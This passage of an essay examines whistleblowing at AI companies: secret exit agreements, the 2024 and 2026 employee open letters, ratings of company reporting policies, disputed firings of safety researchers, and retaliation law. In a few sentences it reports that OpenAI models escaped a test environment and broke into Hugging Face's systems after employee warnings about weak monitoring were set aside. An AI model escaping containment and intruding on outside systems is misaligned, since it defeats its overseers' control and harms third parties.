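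Unfortunately, signers can't list an agreement that forbids them to reveal it exists. A partial solution is for everyone else to state that they haven't signed one, so that silence becomes suspicious. Zvi invited people to do this by liking a post on Twitter. This works only if nearly everyone who hasn't signed takes part. Suppose that 20 out of 100 former employees have signed a secret agreement. If half of the other 80 say they haven't, 60 people remain silent, and only a third of them have signed. If 72 of the 80 say so, 28 remain silent, and 20 of those, about 71%, have signed. Even then, an employer who relied on silence alone would wrongly reject eight people who hadn't signed but never got round to saying so.

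## Employees who warn together: the open letters of 2024 and 2026

Kokotajlo refused the OpenAI exit agreement on his own. On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox revealed the agreement, he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have only weak obligations to tell governments, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees could fill the gap, but broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company that might be failing to deal with them. The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

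1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may also take these concerns to the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
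4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most demanding, since it would sometimes let employees break a promise of secrecy. The signatories softened it by accepting that employees should not reveal secrets unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

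TIME counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Eight of the thirteen had left their companies, and six of them gave their names. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously, which suggests that they took the risk of retaliation seriously.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had announced the committee only a week earlier and that it included many of the company's board members. Google declined to comment.

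### What became of the four commitments

Companies have come closest to meeting the 2024 letter's first demand, that they not bar employees from criticizing them over risks. Two weeks before the letter came out, OpenAI had promised to drop its non-disparagement clauses. That summer Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained such clauses too. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

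These promises are voluntary, and AI companies have gone back on voluntary promises before. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development.

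Progress on reporting channels has been slower. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit, campaigned for other companies to publish their policies. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* described OpenAI as the only major developer to have done so, and said it had acted only under public pressure. According to The Information, one unnamed company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

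By late 2025 not much had changed. Anthropic and xAI each said that they had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private, according to survey answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google DeepMind had no public policy either, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a public policy from Anthropic as forthcoming, and OpenAI (2026) released a revised version of its own policy in January. California law now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

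A published whistleblowing policy can still be bad. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the companies in July 2025 against ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Overall | Channels, access and coverage | Range of people protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 37002 standard | 8.35 | 9.5 | 10 |
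| OpenAI | 3.56 | 6.3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 5.1 | 2 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 3 |

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu scored zero. Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy more than bad rules, since an outside rater can't give marks for a protection that a company won't show. The scores also predate OpenAI's revision and California's requirement. Even so, OpenAI's policy, the best in the industry, scored less than half as high as the standard.

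The third commitment, a culture of open criticism, is harder to check. OpenAI now says that rigorous debate about AI is essential, and some of its researchers publicly describe the AI race as deadly, apparently without repercussions. But criticising the race in general is safer than criticising one's own employer, and OpenAI staff who have criticised the company have mostly done so anonymously.

No company is publicly known to have accepted the fourth commitment. It would be surprising if one did, because the company would give up the right to punish some leaks of its own secrets, and somebody would have to decide when "other processes have failed".

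### From a report to the board

A complaint usually goes first to a manager, the legal department or a hotline, which OpenAI calls the Integrity Line. Someone checks whether the complaint falls under the policy and assigns an investigator, who reads documents, interviews colleagues and recommends what to do. A serious complaint should go to the board of directors, who can overrule the chief executive. The person who complained should then hear the result.

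Anonymous reporting can fail at every stage. If only six people know that a dangerous test ran without monitoring, a report about it must come from one of the six, however good the hotline's software is. The letter's demand for *verifiable* anonymity would help with a different problem, that employees may suspect the company can trace their reports. They can more easily trust an outside body that never learns their names than a company's promise not to look.

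The next weak point is who receives the report. Transformer points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company if the complaint led to a lawsuit. Those lawyers have reason to limit what the company puts in writing. Transformer adds that a general promise of no retaliation may not reassure staff whom OpenAI can dismiss at will.

A safety complaint may also never reach the board. If an engineer says that a model needs another month of tests, the executives responsible for the launch can treat this as an ordinary disagreement about schedules. They may be right, but a delay would hurt them most, so someone without a stake in the launch should decide how to treat the complaint.

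Finally, if nobody tells the engineer what happened to her complaint, she can't know whether the process has failed. A deadline would help. For instance, the policy could let her go to a regulator if the board hasn't answered within 30 days.

It matters whether these channels work, because most people try them first. AIWI cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received its awards had initially raised their concerns internally. (These are people who later went to the regulator, so the figure can't show how often internal reports succeed.)

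### The warnings about model testing at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on 29 September, reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

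The newspaper also reported that workers had for months raised concerns about testing, and had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Two employees said the company dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening its safeguards. In the published reply, he didn't deny that the executives had received the emails or answered them in this way.

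The evidence for the exchange is fairly good, because reporters saw the messages. (The Times discloses in its article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.) It is less clear that listening to the employees would have prevented the attack, because outsiders don't know exactly what monitoring they wanted or whether it would have caught the escape in time. Nor is it clear whether they ever used the Integrity Line. Their emails did reach people with the power to act, which is most of what a reporting channel is supposed to achieve, but the release schedule still took priority.

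Patrick Wardle, a software analyst outside OpenAI, described a similar experience. He said his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled in OpenAI's official bug-reporting programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its head of information security. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid his group $500. An employee with the right friends can presumably get round a bad reporting channel in the same way, but a new hire probably can't.

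The day before the article appeared, OpenAI announced it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Staff warnings can therefore stop a launch at OpenAI, but by then the company had been through two months of bad publicity, and the researchers no longer had to persuade anyone that a model might escape.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control once AI systems automate AI research. They wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace development.

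A copy of the list from the first day, 28 July, posted online in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was 1,324 in early August (Willison, 2026) and later reached 1,386. Two of the thirteen people behind the 2024 letter, Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, also signed this one. Ziegler had joined Anthropic since the 2024 letter.

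The signatories this time included much more powerful people, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces statements from Anthropic, which said it supported the petition, and OpenAI, which said the world might one day need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the tools to do so. Meta declined to comment, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

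### Why it is safer to sign with others

Four of the five current employees who signed the 2024 letter hid their names. Current employees also signed the 2026 letter, and on its first day 267 of the 1,134 signatories, about 24%, hid their names. Support from executives explains some of the difference, but the number of signatories also matters.

Suppose an employer wants to fire five signatories at random as a warning to the rest, and each of them would lose $500,000. If only five people sign, each is certain to lose that amount. If 50 sign, the expected loss is $50,000 each, and if 330 sign, it is about $7,600. The total expected loss is always $2.5 million, so thus far the signatories are only sharing the risk, as people do with insurance. Each new signatory takes on a little of everyone else's risk, so signing is a way for colleagues to support one another without a fund or a law.

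Signing in a large group also reduces the total harm to signers, because it makes retaliation less attractive. A company can get rid of five critics by firing them, but if it fires five out of 330, it still has 325 angry ones whom rivals would love to hire. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are scared of their staff deciding the company is the bad guy, since this makes it harder to keep and recruit talent.

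Retaliation against a large group is also easier to detect. If a tenth of a company's employees leave in a normal year, the departure of one signatory out of five could easily be chance. Among 330 signatories, we would expect about 33 departures, so if 60 left, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and any journalist could count them using the public list. Counting departures is much less useful for detecting subtle punishments, such as dull projects or denied promotions.

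Named signatories also protect the anonymous ones. In 2024, OpenAI's managers knew that four of their employees had signed anonymously, and they could have suspected anyone who had voiced concerns about safety. Once hundreds of colleagues sign openly, voicing concerns is little evidence that someone signed anonymously, and a company that isn't punishing the named signatories has little reason to try to identify the others.

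Somebody has to sign first, but organisers can collect names privately and publish them all together, so that nobody is alone on a public list. Bloomberg reported that employees were circulating *Pacing the Frontier* before it came out, and it had over a thousand names on its first day.

Publishing the names also shows employees how many of their colleagues agree. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. An employee may have had the same worries for years but said nothing because she thought few colleagues shared them. Google and OpenAI employees made this point in an earlier 2026 letter opposing some military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they accused the government of trying to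 divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, which would work only if employees didn't know where the others stood.

Each signature matters less as the list grows. The 1,300th name adds almost nothing to the letter's influence, so a busy engineer can reasonably leave it to others, but if everyone does that, there is no letter. Andrew Trask, quoted by Zvi, estimated that by the evening of the launch about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because they use company sizes from LinkedIn, but most employees clearly did not sign.

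### What a thousand people can agree to say

A letter can contain only what all of its signatories will accept, so a stronger letter would have had fewer and less important signatories. Zvi thought the organisers handled this constraint extremely well. They asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote of "pacing" instead of pausing, and avoided spelling out how bad the worst outcomes could be.

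The personal comments show that signatories disagreed about matters the shared wording leaves out. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that we must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed the same text but opposed a stop and promised to fight any permanent pause. Only 76 of the first 1,171 signatories left a comment on the site, so we know little about the views of the other 94% except that they accepted the shared text.

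Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, accused the signatories of downplaying the danger. He compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a large chance of collapsing, and begin their joint statement by saying that it could greatly improve commutes. Zvi found Soares too harsh overall but agreed that the opening was weak. Soares is right about what readers may miss, because someone who reads that society may need time to "address emerging risks" could easily think of better computer security, while many of the signatories fear losing control of AI altogether.

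The letters also disclose very little, so signing either one was not whistleblowing in the usual sense. The thirteen people who signed in 2024 said that companies held important non-public information, but revealed none of it. The 2026 signatories wrote that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, which Anthropic had already discussed publicly.

The two OpenAI employees who emailed their executives had the opposite problem. They could point to a specific failure while it could still be fixed, but there were only two of them. This is hard to avoid, because the more specific a danger is, the fewer people know about it. A thousand people can't vouch for a gap in the monitoring of one test, but they might publicly support the two who can, or demand the sort of reporting channel that would have taken their emails to the board, as the 2024 signatories did.

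### Credit when the employer agrees

If moral credit depends on sacrifice, most signers of *Pacing the Frontier* deserve only a little. This is especially true at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed. A month earlier, the company had said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause dangerous AI work. An Anthropic employee could be fairly sure that nobody would punish her for signing. A colleague who thought the letter was a mistake may have needed more courage to say so.

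Other signers had less to rely on. Google and Meta never endorsed the letter, although senior people at both companies signed it. At OpenAI, Sam Altman said on a podcast on launch day that it might be necessary to pace AI development, but people who had already signed couldn't have counted on that. As in Kokotajlo's case, credit should depend on what people expected when they acted, so a junior researcher at Meta who signed early, under her own name, deserves more credit than a co-founder of Anthropic.

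When an employer agrees with a letter, the signatories may also be partly responsible. OpenAI could hardly denounce a statement that its own chief scientist had signed. If the letter influenced the company, the signatories deserve some credit, even though they risked little. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and its leaders were already talking about international standards, so it is hard to say how much difference the letter made.

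Endorsing the letter also required little of the companies. The signatories asked the US government to act, so Anthropic and OpenAI could agree without delaying any models. An employee takes a bigger risk when she asks her own employer to make a major sacrifice. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that by September some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter as an Anthropic employee in July, resigned publicly in September.

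By this measure, the four current OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 have one of the strongest claims to credit. They joined a tiny group, criticised companies that disagreed with them, and had vested equity and careers to lose. No one can thank them personally, offer them a job or nominate them for a prize, because the letter lists each only as "Anonymous, currently OpenAI".

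## Dismissals whose cause is disputed

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang and two other safety researchers about two months after Wang signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatories. The company says the three mishandled sensitive information, but they believe they were fired for advocating safety. Anyone who wants to support them has to decide how to do so without knowing who is right. Earlier dismissals at Google and OpenAI raised the same problem.

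### Google, 2020–2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions and said that if Google refused them, she and the company could agree on a date for her to leave. She also sent an internal women's group an email criticising the company's research leadership and its diversity efforts. On 2 December, Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

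Gebru says that Google fired her and that she did not resign. *Thousands petition Google for more answers on departed researcher* (plawiuk, 2020), a reposted news report, gives the company's side. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI at the time, told staff that the paper had not followed the review protocol and had ignored too much relevant research. He said the company had sped up her departure because of the email. Employees replied on Twitter that his account didn't match their experience of research at Google.

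Mitchell publicly criticised how Google had treated Gebru. In January 2021 the company locked her account, and on 19 February it fired her, saying she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly used a script to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be partly true, because collecting evidence against an employer can easily involve breaking its security rules.

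By the morning of 4 December, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter of solidarity with Gebru, according to *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020). BET's *Google Employees Condemn Firing Of Black Co-Worker Who Raised Concerns* later reported over 1,500 Google employees and 2,000 others, and alphabetworkers' *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru* put the total above 4,000 within days. The letter said that Google had terminated her "following unprecedented research censorship", so those who signed it took her side in the dispute. Global Witness and other organisations published their own statement of solidarity.

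Two weeks after Gebru left, some of her colleagues sent management a list of demands, including the removal of a vice president, Megan Kacholia, from their reporting line (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020, *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*). Two engineers, David Baker and Vinesh Kannan, resigned over Gebru's treatment early in 2021. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and had publicly supported Gebru, resigned in April, though his farewell note didn't give her case as the reason. Three groups that represent minorities in AI research also stopped accepting sponsorship from Google, even though they could have used the money.

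Funding for Gebru took longer. On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after she left, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors. Mitchell joined Hugging Face that year. The grants paid for research and a new post for Gebru, but they weren't compensation for lost pay, and someone with no savings could not have waited a year for them.

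### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. In June, Aschenbrenner told Patel that after a security incident he had sent board members a memo arguing that the company did too little to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and that the human resources department had given him a warning. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

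The alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and that sharing drafts this way was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

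Zvi thought the breach seemed technical and harmless. He also noted that people are reluctant to say exactly what someone leaked, so outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI had to fire him. Explaining a dismissal of this kind may require repeating the leak, which also gives an employer with a bad reason an excuse not to explain.

Aschenbrenner got some sympathetic commentary within weeks, but no petition, resignation in solidarity or donation is publicly known. He had little need for donations, since he soon founded an investment fund that came to manage over a billion dollars.

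### Ryan Beiermeister, 2026

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would let verified adults generate erotica. Sam Altman had announced the feature in October 2025. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal reported that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, according to *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026). She had founded a mentoring group for women at the company.

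Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her contributions and said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. An advisory council of outside experts on well-being and AI had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the product, so her objection wasn't eccentric. But the council's request is weak evidence about why she lost her job, because its members had much less to lose.

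No one is publicly known to have petitioned or resigned in support of her, given her a new job, or set up a fund for her. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discussed her case in August, about seven months later, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They wrote that she had also raised child-safety concerns, and that almost no one could prove her firing was retaliation. They used her case to argue for better laws, which may help others in the future more than they help her.

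Her case is harder for supporters than the others because it involves an alleged victim. Anyone who says OpenAI invented the charge also accuses her colleague of lying, or at least of letting the company use him.

### Three safety researchers, 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang had publicly expressed concern about AI risk before OpenAI fired them around the end of September 2026. Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* says OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to that researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired them in simultaneous meetings.

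Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he said that he got no details and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni thought the company was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter on 8 October, the researchers said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source for an article in The Information about new model designs.

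OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company did not say what the breach was. It said it generally kept employment matters private and had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

Outside support came before the researchers had said anything. On 1 October, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported campaigners' alarm. OpenAI had at first declined to name the people it had fired. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) reports that at the end of the month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed.

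OpenAI's staff were much quieter than Google's had been in 2020. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* says that people at OpenAI had not commented at all. They may have been afraid, or they may have known something that made OpenAI's account more believable, so outsiders can infer very little from their silence.

### What a worker has to prove

A worker who sues for retaliation generally has to show four things. The first is that they made a protected disclosure, meaning a report of a kind the relevant law covers. Aschenbrenner's memo might not have qualified, because weak security against spies was not obviously illegal. Gebru's email is a better candidate because discrimination law protects people who oppose discrimination at work, but that protection would not cover a dispute over a research paper.

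The worker must also show that the employer knew about the disclosure. This is easy if she emailed the board but hard if she reported anonymously and her boss guessed her identity, because she has to prove that he guessed. In a large company, it may also be unclear whose knowledge counts. In *Murray v. UBS*, a retaliation case against a bank, the jurors asked the judge whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or everyone who contributed to it. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about the disclosure had affected the decision because of it.

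The third element is an adverse act, such as dismissal, demotion, suspension or harassment. Employers rarely dispute this element after a firing, but it would have been an issue in Gebru's case because Google claimed she had resigned.

The causal link is usually the hardest part to prove. Lawyers look for revealing messages, a sudden fall in performance ratings, or other employees who did what the dismissed person was accused of and kept their jobs. They also look at timing, but it is weaker evidence for safety researchers than for most people. If an accountant reports one fraud in ten years and loses her job a month later, the timing suggests retaliation. Korbak had been raising concerns for months, so his dismissal would have followed a complaint whatever the reason for it.

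### One dismissal under two tests

Courts use different tests to decide whether a disclosure caused a dismissal. Under a "but for" test, the worker must show that she would have kept her job if she hadn't made the disclosure. The disclosure need not be the only cause. The Supreme Court requires this test for retaliation claims under the main federal law on workplace discrimination.

Under a contributing-factor test, a worker need only show that her disclosure played some part in the decision to fire her. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway, which is a higher standard than the worker's "more likely than not".

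Suppose an engineer tells the board that her company skipped a safety test, and a statute protects her report. Six weeks later the company fires her for forwarding an internal document to her personal email, which she admits doing. Her manager had written to a colleague, "After that business with the board, I'm not defending her over this." The company had caught ten other employees forwarding similar documents and fired six of them.

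The message persuades the jury that the report played some part. The jury also concludes from the six firings out of ten that there is a 60% chance the company would have fired her anyway. She loses under the but-for test, because there is only a 40% chance that she would otherwise have kept her job. She wins under the contributing-factor test, because the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. That standard has no legally defined percentage, but if it means about 75%, the company's 60% is too low.

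The result depends on how the company treated the other ten.

| Others fired for the same breach | Chance she would have lost her job anyway | But-for test | Contributing-factor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | Engineer wins | Engineer wins |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | Company wins | Engineer wins |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | Company wins | Company wins |

With these thresholds, the tests give different results only when the chance is between 50% and 75%. But a real worker may not know how many colleagues broke the same rule, because the company holds the records. The contributing-factor test gives the company a reason to produce them, while under the but-for test the worker has to obtain them. These records are especially important when the alleged offence is mishandling information, as it was for Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and the three researchers. If many employees break such rules, a company can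 choose to enforce them only against those it dislikes.

### *Murray v. UBS*

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and regulations required him to reach his own conclusions. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him, despite a recent strong performance review. UBS fired Murray about a month after his second complaint. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the bank attributed his firing to a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of other jobs.

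Murray won before a jury in 2017, but the Second Circuit appeals court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because the judge hadn't told the jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a whistleblower under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act must prove that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, but needn't prove that the employer acted out of hostility. A manager who fires a whistleblower because clients find him awkward has still fired him for whistleblowing, even if the manager likes him. Ogletree notes that two justices cautioned that the disclosure must still be a reason for the decision.

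UBS then challenged the verdict on another ground. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three Second Circuit judges held this too broad, because a disclosure must actually help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that, fearing a whistleblower might sue, consults a lawyer before firing him. The whistleblowing has affected how the company fires him, but it need not have contributed to the decision. Many other appeals courts have used the "tends to affect" wording, though the majority said none had considered whether it belonged in a jury instruction.

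The ruling cost Murray his $903,300 award and $1.77 million towards his legal bills, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). Both appeals court rulings concerned what the judge had told the jury, and neither found that UBS had fired Murray for an innocent reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. According to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026), a judge ordered a retrial in February 2026 and the parties settled the next month. The settlement left no final verdict on why UBS had fired Murray fourteen years earlier.

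AI workers have also begun to sue. A former xAI engineer claims in a California lawsuit that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. A lawsuit can force an employer to hand over messages it would not release voluntarily. But a verdict can take years, and the worker may need supporters' help before then.

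### Helping before the facts are known

Dismissed workers need help most in the first few weeks, when almost nobody outside the company knows what happened. They have to preserve evidence, meet filing deadlines and decide whether to sign an exit agreement. An engineer on an H-1B work visa usually has no more than 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

Legal advice is a good form of early support because it doesn't depend on who is right. We let people accused of crimes have lawyers without deciding that they are innocent, and a donor who pays for a lawyer needn't say anything about the employer. A lawyer can also read the documents in confidence and tell the client if she has a weak case. Help with living costs needn't depend on who is right either, but it should depend on need. Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister presumably needed it less than a junior researcher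 would.

This kind of support will sometimes go to people who deserved to lose their jobs. Suppose a legal defence fund gives $30,000 to every dismissed AI worker who asks, and half of them turn out to have suffered retaliation. The fund then spends $60,000 for each person it set out to help. That seems reasonable, since a fund that waited for proof would usually pay too late to help.

Public praise, unlike financial support, makes a claim about what happened. If supporters praise someone as a whistleblower fired for telling the truth, but the company actually fired her for harassing a colleague, they wrong the colleague and make people less likely to believe the next whistleblower. They also can't take back praise as easily as a fund can stop paying.

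Withholding praise also hurts the researchers. OpenAI publicly accused the three of breaking its trust, and future employers will read that accusation. If supporters say nothing until the facts come out, the company's version goes unchallenged while the researchers look for work.

Supporters can partly avoid this problem by praising what nobody disputes. OpenAI itself thanked the three for their work and their willingness to speak up. While still employed there, Korbak had written under his own name that he was unhappy with much of what the company did. That took some courage whatever the reason for his dismissal, so supporters can give him moral credit for it now. But they need to know why he was dismissed before they say OpenAI owes him compensation.

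Many outsiders went further and believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. Girish Sastry, a former employee quoted by Zvi, wrote that the company had been in this situation many times. A pattern is stronger evidence about the company than about any one person. If four disputed dismissals each have a 30% chance of being retaliation, and the cases are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one was. Someone could reasonably think both that the company probably retaliates against some people and that each particular dismissal was probably justified.

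Supporters who hold that view can demand better procedures without taking sides. They could ask OpenAI to give every dismissed worker written reasons and to let an independent reviewer check those reasons in confidence, which would protect company secrets and the privacy of anyone who had complained. The three researchers made a similar request on behalf of their former colleagues, asking for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Zvi called the quality of those rules a key early test of whether OpenAI meant what it said about open discussion.

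## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. He was not fired, so there is no dispute about why he left. He resigned two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares. His post drew more than 100 million views, although he accused no one of a specific offence and better-known people had been giving much the same warning for years. Any credit he deserves is for leaving and saying why, because he exposed very little.

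### What he said and what he gave up

Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He did most of this work at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He moved because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with The Wall Street Journal. He found Anthropic's efforts sincere but came to think that no company could responsibly build AGI without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

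In his post, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that helps to build ever more capable AI until people lose control of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't really taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed no rival would be as careful as they were, so they had to reach superintelligence first. He added that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

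In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, he also urged researchers at AI companies, including his former colleagues, to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that it would all happen anyway. He was fairly hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more feasible. He thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

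The next day he spoke to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before their stock vests. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. This is a prediction about incentives that nobody can check against a document.

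Coxon hasn't said how much Anthropic equity he gave up. Suppose the company had promised him $2 million of shares over four years, with the first eighth vesting after six months. By resigning, he would have given up $250,000 that he had already done two-thirds of the work for, and another $1.75 million that would have taken years to earn. His first shares would have vested in early November, and Anthropic went public on 18 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. He could have expected the listing, since the company had filed for it in June.

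Anthropic did nothing wrong by keeping the shares. OpenAI had threatened to take vested equity from Kokotajlo, but Coxon left before an ordinary deadline. If anyone owes him repayment, it is therefore the public, and he had little need for the money because he still owned shares in OpenAI.

### Agreement inside Anthropic, and silence from the top

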